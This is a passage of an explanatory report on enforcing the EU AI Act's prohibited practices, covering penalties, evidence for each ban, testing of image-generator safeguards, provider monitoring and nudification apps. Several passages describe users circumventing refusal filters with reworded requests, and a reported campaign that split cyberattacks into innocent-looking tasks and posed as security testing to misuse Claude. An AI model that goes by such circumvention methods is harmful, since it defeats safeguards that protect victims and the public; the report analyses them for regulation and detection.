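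The Act's timetable explains the disagreement. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, a copy of the provision as amended, the chapters on governance and penalties applied from 2 August 2025. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate and the right to complain, has no special starting date, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the Act set fines for breaking Article 5, but authorities could not yet use its procedures for investigating a breach. A national law might in principle have filled the gap, but the member states that the Commission consulted said enforcement was not yet operational.

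The bans still had some legal force in the meantime. Paul, Weiss advised that anyone affected could ask a national court to enforce them directly, for example by ordering a company to stop a banned practice, although the Act gives no express right to damages.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that they were still naming them. It did not say how many states had finished, so it is hard to judge how much of the EU had a working enforcer when the powers took effect.

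### Complaints and penalties

Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the practice has affected them. The AI Office can also act on these complaints. Article 87 covers reports of breaches and protects the people who make them. Since people rarely learn that their faces are in a database, reports from employees could matter more than complaints. Both articles are in the market surveillance chapter, so the Act's own protection for whistleblowers also began only in August 2026.

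Fines for breaking Article 5 are capped at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The percentage cap is higher once turnover passes €500 million, and would allow a fine of €7 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. Authorities must keep penalties proportionate and consider the interests of small firms. The AI Office can also charge a company that refuses an inspection or ignores a decision up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

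Some of the conduct that the AI Act prohibits is also a crime, especially conduct covered by the two new bans. The EU's amending regulation allows criminal prosecution, but if a penalty under the AI Act is itself criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against punishing somebody twice for the same conduct.

### The record so far

The first year of the bans produced no confirmed penalty under Article 5. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action on the prohibited practices. A few websites claim that regulators issued fines or orders around that time, but those claims deserve no weight unless an authority confirms them, particularly since the Act's investigative powers did not yet apply. In May, the European Commission was still reporting a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions.

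By early October 2026 authorities had held their full powers for only about two months. The AI Office may take twice that long to answer a national authority's request, and even a vigorous regulator would struggle to investigate a company, hear its defence and fine it in two months. An empty enforcement record is therefore weak evidence of whether companies have obeyed the bans or whether authorities can prove a breach. The data protection fines against Clearview AI are better evidence that investigators can prove the kind of conduct the bans cover.

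### The Commission's review of the list

The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. In its first review, it set two conditions for adding a practice: the practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

Most member states in the relevant working group saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than a tenth of them proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the consultation may overstate support for it.

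The European Commission also sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or came close enough to need checking. These proportions are rough because the database draws mainly on news reports from around the world, and its summaries are often too short to show whether a ban would apply.

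In its review, the Commission identified one likely gap in the bans, for AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. These systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything, so the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover them. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament had already proposed bans by early 2026, before the review appeared, and Parliament adopted its position in June, less than a month after the review.

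Other practices went onto a monitoring list: emotion recognition in migration control, addictive design, and AI used for scams. The Commission thinks the bans on manipulation and exploitation may already cover the worst scams, if the financial harm is significant and an authority can trace it to the AI system. It takes a similar view of AI companions and therapy chatbots that manipulate their users.

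One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. Of all the proposals in the review, this one came closest to addressing a catastrophic risk. The European Commission replied that existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and attacks on computer systems, seemed to cover the danger well enough, though it kept the idea under observation. Those laws may be enough to punish an attacker, but a criminal law against cyberattacks does not necessarily stop anyone from selling the AI system used to carry them out.

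Most of the evidence was about a year old when the review appeared, since the consultations ran from May to July 2025 and the incident data stopped in May. A second review is due before the end of 2026. If it finds that Article 5 should change, that will require new legislation, whereas the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list itself. Legislation takes time even when there is wide agreement. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, at first without the two new bans, which will take effect just over a year after that proposal.

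## Which technical judgments do these bans still require?

An investigator can prove most of a face-scraping case from code, logs and sales records. Several other bans in Article 5 contain conditions that such records may not be enough to prove, such as whether a chatbot changed somebody's decision or whether a prediction of crime was based "solely" on a profile. Some conditions in a ban can be easy to prove and others hard, so the table sorts conditions rather than whole practices.

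| Condition | Main evidence | What someone must judge about the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces into a database without a target | Crawler code, starting addresses, download records | Which part of the scraping is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Manuals, screens, contracts, training records | What the product's output stands for |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Permits and records of each use | Usually very little |
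| Social scoring | The scores, and how firms or officials acted on them | Little, because the hard question is whether the treatment was justified |
| Manipulating or exploiting people, with significant harm | Internal documents, experiments on users, victims' losses | Whether the system changed what people did |
| Predicting crime "solely" from profiling or personality | Lists of inputs, police case files | Which inputs affect the prediction |
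| Inferring a sensitive trait from bodily data | Output labels, training data | Whether an innocently named output stands for the trait |
| Supplying a tool meant to make intimate images without consent | Advertising, instructions, sign-up process | Usually very little |
| Supplying a general tool that can make such images | Test results, reports of misuse | How reliably the safeguards work |
| Using a tool to make such images | Requests, uploaded photographs, logs | Usually very little |

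Only the condition on general tools that can make intimate images will nearly always require model evaluation. Some of the other conditions require it when the parties dispute the facts.

### What people did

Ordinary evidence can establish much of a case under the ban on inferring emotions at work. An employment contract shows that the person was an employee, and an invoice shows that the employer bought the software. The investigator still has to find out what the software infers. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding from it that the person is happy is. The Commission treats sickness and tiredness as physical states, so the ban does not cover systems that check professional drivers for fatigue.

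Suppose a call centre buys software that gives each agent an "energy score" based on the sound of their voice, and an investigator has to decide whether the software is meant to infer emotions. If the seller advertises it as a way to identify bored staff, then it is. If the brochure mentions only pitch and speed, the investigator can ask how the developer trained the software. If people listened to recordings and marked each speaker as bored or enthusiastic, and the software learned to reproduce their marks, then the score stands for an emotion, whatever the seller calls it. The investigator doesn't have to find out whether the score is right, because the ban covers software meant to infer emotions even if it does so badly.

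If the developer kept no training records, she might have to play recordings of bored and cheerful speakers to the software and compare the scores, which would be a small model evaluation. She wouldn't need one if an employer uploaded a video of a meeting to a general-purpose chatbot and asked who looked unhappy, since the request shows what the employer wanted to know.

Social scoring also leaves records, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it. A housing office's files would show that it turned down an applicant and that her score was the reason. It is hard to judge whether the refusal was disproportionate, but a lawyer can argue about that without knowing how the software calculated the score.

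### Whether people were harmed

The ban on manipulation applies only if there is a risk of significant harm and a manipulative technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

An authority therefore has to compare what people did with what they would have done otherwise. According to Foo (2025), in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police*, the Commission's guidelines rule out using AI to trick a website's users into spending money. Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that only one item is left. The shop shows this claim to a random half of its visitors, and 6 percent of them buy the item, compared with 4 percent of the others. About a third of the purchases by visitors who saw the claim would not have happened without it.

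Online companies often run experiments like this, so the shop may already have the best evidence. A statistician could interpret it without examining the model. But the experiment would not identify which customers the lie persuaded. Someone would also have to decide whether an unwanted €40 purchase is significant harm, and whether thousands of small losses add up to it.

A violation is harder to prove if a chatbot tells each user something different and nobody ran an experiment. The authority could interview people who lost money and read their conversations with the chatbot. It could also evaluate the model by holding test conversations and counting how often the chatbot deceives the tester.

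How much an authority needs to evaluate a system depends partly on when it acts. After people have suffered harm, it can study what happened to them. If the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, the authority can act sooner, but it then has to predict what the system will do, and tests may be the best evidence it can get.

### How the system works

To apply the ban on crime prediction, an authority has to know what a prediction is based on. Software might, for example, score people's risk of committing burglary from their age, address, debts and any fingerprints police have found at a crime scene. The list of inputs suggests that the score is based partly on physical evidence. But a trained model may give one of its inputs almost no weight, and a vendor could add an input just to escape the ban.

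An engineer can check whether a prediction rests "solely" on the profile by taking a sample of cases, changing only the fingerprint entry and seeing whether the score changes. This tests the system, but it doesn't require a theory of what the software can do in general. The Act doesn't specify how much the score has to change before a prediction no longer rests "solely" on the profile, so a court would have to decide.

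The exception for software that supports a human assessment is easier to check, because dated case files would show whether a detective had verifiable facts before looking at the software's score.

The ban on biometric categorisation raises a similar problem when a product's labels look harmless. A camera system might sort a shop's customers into "segment A" and "segment B". If almost everyone in segment B belonged to one ethnic group, an investigator would have reason to suspect that the system infers race. She could confirm the pattern by running the system on photographs of people whose ethnicity she knows. The pattern alone would not prove that the system was meant to infer race, since it might be sorting people by something that varies with ethnicity, such as style of dress. Design documents or the developer's training labels would be stronger evidence.

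Enforcing any of the bans also requires deciding whether the software is an "AI system", because the bans cover nothing else. The Act defines the term partly by whether the software infers from its input how to produce an output. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Commission published guidelines on this definition and on the prohibited practices in February 2025. A crawler that follows only fixed rules written by a programmer may fall outside the definition, but one that picks out faces with a trained neural network very probably falls within it. An engineer can usually tell the two apart by reading the code.

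### The ban on intimate images

Article 5(1a) sets separate tests for supplying a system that makes intimate images and for using one, and they require very different evidence.

A provider breaks the ban by supplying a tool whose intended purpose is to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If an app is advertised as a way to undress anyone in a photograph, the advertisement is proof of that purpose. The app's maker might reply that it is only for customers who have the person's consent. But under the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, such an app is expected to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. An investigator could sign up, upload a photograph and see whether the app asks for the pictured person's consent.

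Consent could still be hard to prove in a particular case. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher interviewed in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it.

A provider can also break the ban with a general image generator that it never meant for this purpose. In that case an authority has to establish several things:

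- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make prohibited images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- A user can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

"Reproducible" means that one user's screenshot is unlikely to be enough. Somebody has to repeat the request, or make similar ones, and check whether the image appears again.

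The regulation does not define "significant technical modification". A user who rewords a request hasn't modified anything, but someone who spends weeks retraining an open-weight model on pornography probably has. It is harder to classify a user who downloads a small add-on, trained by somebody else, that restores what the developer removed. An expert could explain how much work and skill this takes, but a court would have to decide whether the modification is significant.

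The standard for safeguards is the most demanding condition. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images in each specific case. Providers may remove sexual pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its output, restrict what customers may do or watch for abuse. In *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the law firm William Fry infers from this list that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. The firm advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence of their safeguards and testing, and a procedure for acting on reports of misuse.

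For general image generators, the ban depends partly on the technology, since Article 5(1a) expressly lists a system's design, training and capabilities among the relevant facts. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the ban concerns a system's intended purpose and the way people use it, "not the technology itself". This is accurate for apps built to undress people and for those who use them, but less so for general generators. William Fry writes more exactly that "capability alone does not engage the prohibition". A capable model with good safeguards is lawful, but to find out whether the safeguards are good, someone has to see what the system produces when people try to misuse it.

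The ban on use requires much less technical evidence, because it depends on the deployer's purpose. A photo studio that asks an image generator to undress a client without her consent breaks the ban, even if the generator has excellent safeguards and the studio had to get around them. But a studio doesn't break it by using a generator with no safeguards if it makes only landscapes. An investigator would read a studio's requests and look at the photographs it uploaded. If the studio had sent twenty increasingly explicit requests until one succeeded, it would be hard to claim that the result was an accident.

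The rule whose breach is easiest to prove does not cover many of the people who make such images. William Fry points out that the Act exempts personal use, so private individuals fall mainly under national criminal law. The Act can therefore hinder a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home only through its rules on supply. If he uses a general image generator rather than a dedicated app, the supply rule that applies is the one on safeguards.

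### A thousand clean tests

Suppose a provider sends its image generator 1,000 requests for prohibited images and gets none. Let *p* be the long-run share of such requests that would produce a prohibited image. If the requests are independent, the chance of getting no prohibited images in 1,000 requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.3 percent, and lower when *p* is higher. The upper limit on *p* is therefore about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, or about 3,000 prohibited images per million requests.

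The calculation gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. That limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. The provider would need about 300,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, and about three million to rule out a rate above one in a million.

The regulation does not specify whether a system that fails 0.3 percent of the time "reliably" prevents prohibited images. At that rate, a user who made about 230 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one prohibited image, and a popular service could receive that many attempts in minutes.

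Two generators with the same average failure rate can also differ in a way that matters under Article 5(1a). One might fail at random on one attempt in a thousand, whatever the request. The other might refuse 999 out of every 1,000 differently worded requests but always comply with the remaining one. The second is much more dangerous, because somebody will find the wording that works and post it online, and its failure is much more clearly "reproducible". A provider that tests each wording only once cannot tell the two apart.

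The calculation also holds only if the test requests resemble real users' requests. People who want prohibited images change their wording when a request fails, and they learn from one another. Testing with a thousand blunt requests would therefore do little to show whether the filter stops a determined user, and a provider could get flattering results by choosing requests its filter was sure to catch. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring safeguards to account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around them, but the tester still has to judge which tricks are foreseeable.

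Somebody must also decide which outputs count as failures. The ban followed an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, which the social network X's chatbot, Grok, briefly let users make. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that these included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban's recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Some of the pictures that helped bring about the ban may therefore fall outside it, depending on how much they revealed. A tester who counted every bikini picture as a failure would report a higher failure rate than one who followed the recitals.

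Tests for child sexual abuse material face a further obstacle because producing the material is normally a crime. The exception for testers applies only where national law recognises a defence for such work, so a provider may be unable to run enough realistic tests for a reliable statistical estimate. Testers of the ban on intimate images can avoid this problem by using photographs of consenting adults.

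The Commission published draft guidelines on the two new bans on 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). Providers therefore had to decide what counted as adequate before they had a draft to follow. Final guidelines could make the standard clearer, but like the 2025 guidelines, they would not bind the courts.

### Different readings of the same text

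People may disagree about what Article 5 of the AI Act forbids even when nobody disputes the facts. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for such disagreements systematically, using language models as readers. They gave nine leading models the text of ten provisions of EU law, including Article 5. Each model turned each provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions joined by logical operators such as "and" and "or". The top of each Article 5 tree was the conclusion that a practice is prohibited.

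Another language model then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees with enough in common, a logic program searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave opposite answers. Finally, a language model turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

The trees often gave different answers even when most of their structure matched. In the clearest example from Article 5, half the models classified an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement as prohibited, and half did not. Vernie and Grabmair report that legal commentators also disagree on this question.

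The disagreement is understandable, because Article 5 forbids biometric categorisation that infers race but makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. One can read the exception as freeing the police from the ban altogether or, more narrowly, as allowing them to organise their image collections but not to infer an individual's race. No test of the system would show which reading is correct.

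This study is better evidence that Article 5 is ambiguous than of how often lawyers would disagree about it. Its readers were language models, and Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions complex enough to allow different interpretations. They checked whether the model that matched the conditions did so consistently, but could not measure whether it did so correctly because no answer key exists. They expect that two legal experts would match the conditions differently. The overlap with the published commentary is the most persuasive evidence, since it shows that at least one of the disagreements was not a quirk of the models.

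Companies that cannot afford a lawyer may turn to online compliance checkers, most of which ask questions about an AI system and report which of the Act's rules apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, chosen from 45 partly by popularity. One, run by a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The European Commission runs another.

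The researchers wrote six scenarios, each meant to fall under a different part of the Act. In the scenario for the prohibited practices, an employer uses emotion recognition at work. The others included software that screens job applications and an email spam filter. The researchers entered all six into the eight questionnaire-based checkers and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

The reports varied widely in quality. Many gave a level of risk without establishing whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which affects the user's duties. They often used uncertain or conditional language, and their advice tended to repeat the law instead of explaining what to do next. Tao and colleagues also could not reproduce some results. They conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may lead companies to believe wrongly that they comply.

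These findings cover the whole Act, and only one scenario in six involved a banned practice, so they are weaker evidence about Article 5 than Vernie and Grabmair's. But they show a limit that better legal drafting would not remove. The researchers worked out each answer from a prepared fact sheet, so they already knew that the employer's software recognised emotions. A real employer whose software produces an "energy score" might not know whether it does, and he couldn't find out by filling in a questionnaire. Tao and colleagues list the failure to check users' answers among the tools' faults.

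### Courts and expert witnesses

A defender of use-based bans can answer that courts have always dealt with questions like these. Judges decide whether a surgeon was negligent or a car's brakes were defective by hearing experts on the particular case, without needing a general theory of surgery or brakes. They could decide in the same way whether a certain chatbot manipulated its users, and each ruling would guide later ones.

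Relying on courts works well for disagreements about what the law means. If a national court asks the Court of Justice whether police may categorise people by race, a single ruling will settle the matter across the EU. Relying on courts also works for past events that left good records. After examining one product for one purpose, an expert can explain to a judge what an energy score stands for, or whether fingerprints affected a prediction of burglary.

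An authority that tackled the worst products first could win many cases, even about safeguards, because it takes far fewer tests to show that a system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Suppose an investigator sends an image generator 50 ordinary requests for prohibited images and it produces 30 of them. Even after allowing for chance, the true failure rate for such requests is very probably above 40 percent, and no court would need a precise definition of "reliably" to call that a failure. The investigator would still have to evaluate the model, but this would take only an afternoon and a list of requests.

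The answer is much less convincing when failures are rare. If the investigator got two prohibited images from 5,000 requests, the provider's expert could say that the requests were unrealistic, that the two images did not show an identifiable person, or that no competitor does better. The authority's expert could reply that real users are more persistent than the test was. The judge would have to choose between them without an agreed test design or an agreed maximum failure rate. Expert witnesses on brakes can usually cite published standards, and a court hearing such a case about AI would want something similar.

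A company that is about to release an image generator also has to decide how much testing is enough before it has a court ruling to guide it, and it risks a large fine if it guesses wrong. It might be overcautious and block harmless pictures as well, or carelessly release the generator and hope that nobody complains.

Software also changes faster than courts work. A judge can rule on the version of a generator that an expert tested, but the provider may have replaced the model, the filter or both by the time of the judgment. The ruling would still help clarify what "reliably" means, but somebody would have to test each new version against that standard.

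## How can a prohibited use be found when the model is general-purpose or runs on a private computer?

An expert can examine a chatbot for a court only after somebody has suspected a breach, but 56 percent of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not indicate who would notice one. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, 30 percent call for monitoring without naming a monitor, and 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, name somebody else. These other monitors include police and sectoral authorities in Taiwan and, in Singapore, a returning officer, the official who runs an election. None of the specialised AI regulators in the study, including the European AI Office, has a stated duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition.

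Absolute bans are the least likely to specify a way of detecting a breach, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Schwab and colleagues explain that such bans are mostly found in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing. Bans with conditions are more often part of regimes that already have supervisors. Police can still look for a crime when the statute doesn't specify how to detect it.

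How much investigators can find depends heavily on where the AI runs. Nudification apps are a good example because researchers and journalists have traced them through advertising, app stores, hosted chatbots and message boards.

### Products sold for a forbidden purpose

Anyone who sells a product for a forbidden purpose has to tell customers what it does, and investigators can read its adverts too. The business will also have contracts, invoices and manuals, which an authority can demand once it knows who the seller is.

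In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company it holds responsible for a group of nudification apps called CrushAI. According to The Next Web (2026), the company had run more than 87,000 adverts across at least 135 Facebook pages. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes an app whose social media adverts offered nude images of real women, made without their consent. Its app store listing described an entirely different service, so an investigator who looked only there would have missed the best evidence of the app's purpose.

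Another network, of more than 400 apps and websites, hid its purpose more thoroughly. According to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*, they posed as pet-photo editors, language tutors and workout coaches. Under certain conditions, an app loaded a hidden interface where users could buy credits and generate explicit images and videos from photographs they uploaded. One condition appeared to be that the user had installed the app after tapping an advert for the hidden features, so an app store reviewer who had not come from such an advert would probably have seen only the ordinary features. AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation, first noticed the network in early September 2026, and WIRED published the findings in November.

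Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, took the apps' code apart and found advertising trackers and a list of related apps and web domains. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that these led to Chinese developers and to KeLing Technology Limited, a Hong Kong company. AI Forensics could therefore use code and adverts to establish the apps' purpose, without measuring what the underlying model could do. But the network seems to have been publishing apps for about a year by then. In September, 27 of them were live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total.

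An advert is much less useful as evidence if the product is a general photo editor. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports on a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could make sexual images of a person without consent with 109 of the apps, and another 16 refused only some of their attempts. Yet the makers present these apps as harmless fun. In one typical description, the maker invites users to make their friends laugh. The researchers found out what the apps would do only by testing them.

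An app store can't identify a nudification tool by looking for one telltale function. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, points out that the operations these tools rely on are harmless individually and common in legitimate software. It treats isolating the harmful capability as an unsolved problem. Laws in England and Wales and in Texas instead define a generator of illegal images by the intent behind it. To prove intent, an investigator needs adverts, internal messages or a record of how the maker responded to complaints.

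### Requests to a hosted model

When a general-purpose model runs on a company's servers, the evidence of a prohibited use is usually in the customer's requests. Outsiders learn of it only if the customer publishes the result, as happened with X's chatbot, Grok. After Grok gained image editing in late December 2025, users created sexualised images of women and girls and shared them on X, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps* cites an estimate of about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

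The European Commission asked X for information and in January 2026 opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X also faced an investigation under the GDPR. The AI Act did not yet contain its ban on intimate images, but European Newsroom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was already considering one. Outsiders could discover what Grok was doing without X's internal records, but if Grok had delivered the same images in private chats, they would have had to rely on victims' reports and leaks.

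A company that hosts a model can keep each prompt and answer, along with the customer's email address, payment details and network address. Monitoring typically starts with a *classifier*, a program trained to sort text or images into categories, which scores requests and answers. A high score may make the system refuse at once. It may also send the conversation to a slower, more careful model or to a member of staff, who can check what else the account has done. The company can then close the account or tell the police. X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, a threat X can carry out only if it can connect a prompt to an account.

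Providers publicly report some of the misuse they catch. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few. It divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and pretended to be testing security for a legitimate firm. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in September and spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it identified them.

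The case is good evidence that a provider can use its logs to detect a purpose that no single request makes obvious. But it doesn't reliably show how much misuse providers find overall, because companies choose which cases to publish and cannot report the misuse they miss. Outsiders can also seldom check a company's account against its logs.

Logs also lack some of the facts that bans depend on. If a customer uploads a video and asks who looks unhappy, the provider may be unable to tell whether it shows a staff meeting or a family dinner, and only the staff meeting could involve a breach. A photograph does not show whether the woman in it has consented to a nude version. If a start-up builds an app on the provider's model, the provider may see only the start-up's account. An authority would then have to combine the provider's logs with the start-up's customer records, and perhaps with an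 employer's files.

### A billion conversations

Suppose a provider hosts a billion conversations, and one in 100,000 involves a prohibited use. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the prohibited conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, but favorable to the classifier.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conversations | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
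| Permitted conversations | 999,990,000 | 999,990 | 998,990,010 |

The classifier flags 9,900 prohibited conversations and about a million permitted ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If the provider closed an account after every flag, nearly everyone it punished would be innocent. Having staff review each flagged conversation for one minute would take almost 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people.

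The million false alarms come from permitted conversations, so catching the last 100 prohibited ones would not reduce them. The provider has to lower the false-alarm rate. For even half of its flags to be correct, it would have to cut that rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, the same as the share of conversations that are prohibited.

The provider can do better by judging accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose the billion conversations come from 10 million accounts with 100 conversations each, and 500 of those accounts produce all the prohibited conversations, 20 each. If false alarms occur at random and the provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags, it will review nearly all of the 500 and about 1,500 innocent ones, so about one in four reviewed accounts will be guilty.

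In practice, however, false alarms are not random, because a nurse who asks about anatomy or a novelist who writes about murder may set off the classifier repeatedly. The three-flag rule would also miss somebody who makes only one prohibited request, which is a much more serious failure when the request could help to kill people than when it is for spam.

Judging accounts also intrudes more on privacy, because the provider has to store conversations long enough to link them into a history of each customer. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Staff may read some of these conversations because of a false alarm, thieves may steal them, and a court may order the provider to hand them over. A provider can reduce these risks by deleting its logs after a few weeks, but this also destroys the evidence of any prohibited use discovered later.

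EU legislators have been wary of this kind of surveillance. The Digital Services Act rules out any general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what their users store or transmit, though it is less clear how that rule applies to a chatbot. Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on the prohibited use it is meant to find. Many people might accept a million false alarms to stop someone from making a biological weapon. The same intrusion would be hard to justify for finding employers who use AI to infer their employees' moods, since the employees can often notice and complain.

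### Models on private computers

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a log of their requests, and there may be no account or payment to trace. Investigators may learn what the person did only from the harm it caused, from what the person distributes, or from the computer if they seize it.

Companies cannot hide a forbidden use quite so easily by running the model themselves. An employer that infers emotions with software on its own servers is still a deployer, so the ban applies. Its managers must see the scores to act on them, its technicians must maintain the software, and staff may notice the cameras. Any of these people could report the use, and an authority could then demand the documents.

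The AI Act exempts private individuals' purely personal use of AI. If the police find fake nudes of a colleague on a man's laptop, and he made them only for himself, they have to rely on national criminal law. The exemption does not protect a company that supplied him with a nudification tool, and releasing the tool under an open-source licence would not exempt the company from Article 5.

What counts as "purely personal" is less clear. In 2003 the Court of Justice held, under an older data protection law, that publishing information about people on the open internet was not a purely personal activity. If courts read the AI Act the same way, a man who posted the fake nudes publicly might lose the exclusion, and one who sold them would have an even weaker claim to it.

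Legislators knew they could not police private use directly. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so the ban on intimate images was aimed at the technology. His admission counts against the argument that use-based rules are attractive because authorities can enforce them by observing conduct. Where authorities could not observe conduct, legislators added a duty on providers to build safeguards, and an authority has to test a model to find out whether those safeguards work.

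Many offenders publish the evidence themselves. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, found that a common motive was to humiliate the victim in public, and that people posted nudified images openly to do as much harm as possible and to attract other users. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines nudified images on 4chan, an anonymous message board, because earlier research had covered the tools and their sellers but not the images people made and exchanged. But a posted image doesn't necessarily reveal who made it or with what software, and researchers cannot count the images that people keep private or send only to somebody they are blackmailing.

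A seized computer can supply much of the evidence that a model was put to a prohibited use. An ordinary image model on it would prove very little, since such models have many lawful uses. Saved prompts, a folder of results and an add-on trained on photographs of one woman would be far stronger evidence. An offender may also have assembled a tool from parts that are harmless separately. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* suggests that investigators could reconstruct such tools more easily if researchers knew which parts contribute most to the harm. But the police need a suspect before they can seize anything. If somebody used a local model to help design a pathogen, the police might have no evidence of it until there was an outbreak.

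### App stores, adverts and payments

Authorities can also pressure the businesses through which people find, install and pay for a tool. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps these intermediaries for AI-generated intimate images. Search engines and app stores help people discover the tools, adverts on large social networks bring in customers, and newcomers to online communities learn from experienced users. ISD found that hosting was concentrated and that the tools it studied belonged to a few clusters of operators, which suggests that a few well-chosen interventions could affect many sites.

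This will probably reduce the number of users. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the face-swapping programs that used to dominate took considerable technical skill, whereas commercial services have made such images very easy to produce. People who would tap an advert may not bother to install an open-weight model, find the right add-ons and learn to use them. But intermediaries can do little about someone who already has the software they need on their own computer.

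App stores have repeatedly removed or suspended nudification apps, often after outsiders reported them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and reported 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Apple then removed 24 apps and Google suspended several. In November, Apple removed another 19 after WIRED asked about the AI Forensics findings. Apple said the apps had changed after passing review. Google had already removed most of those in its own store before WIRED contacted it.

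Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, counted 135 apps available to test accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy. The January study searched differently, so the two counts do not show that the number grew. Both included apps that could put a person in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Apple objected that some of the apps counted in October were mainstream editors that could not produce nudes, according to International Business Times' *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026). The group's total of 5.5 billion downloads is therefore a poor guide to how many people wanted a nudification tool. An authority that ordered stores to remove nudification apps would first have to settle the same dispute over which apps qualify.

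Removing an app from a store also does not remove it from customers' phones. By 28 September, Apple had taken down 25 of the apps in the October study, and Google had taken down six. All of these apps still worked on the group's test phones. On 16 October Apple changed its review guidelines to cover AI-generated intimate images explicitly, along with features that developers hide during review.

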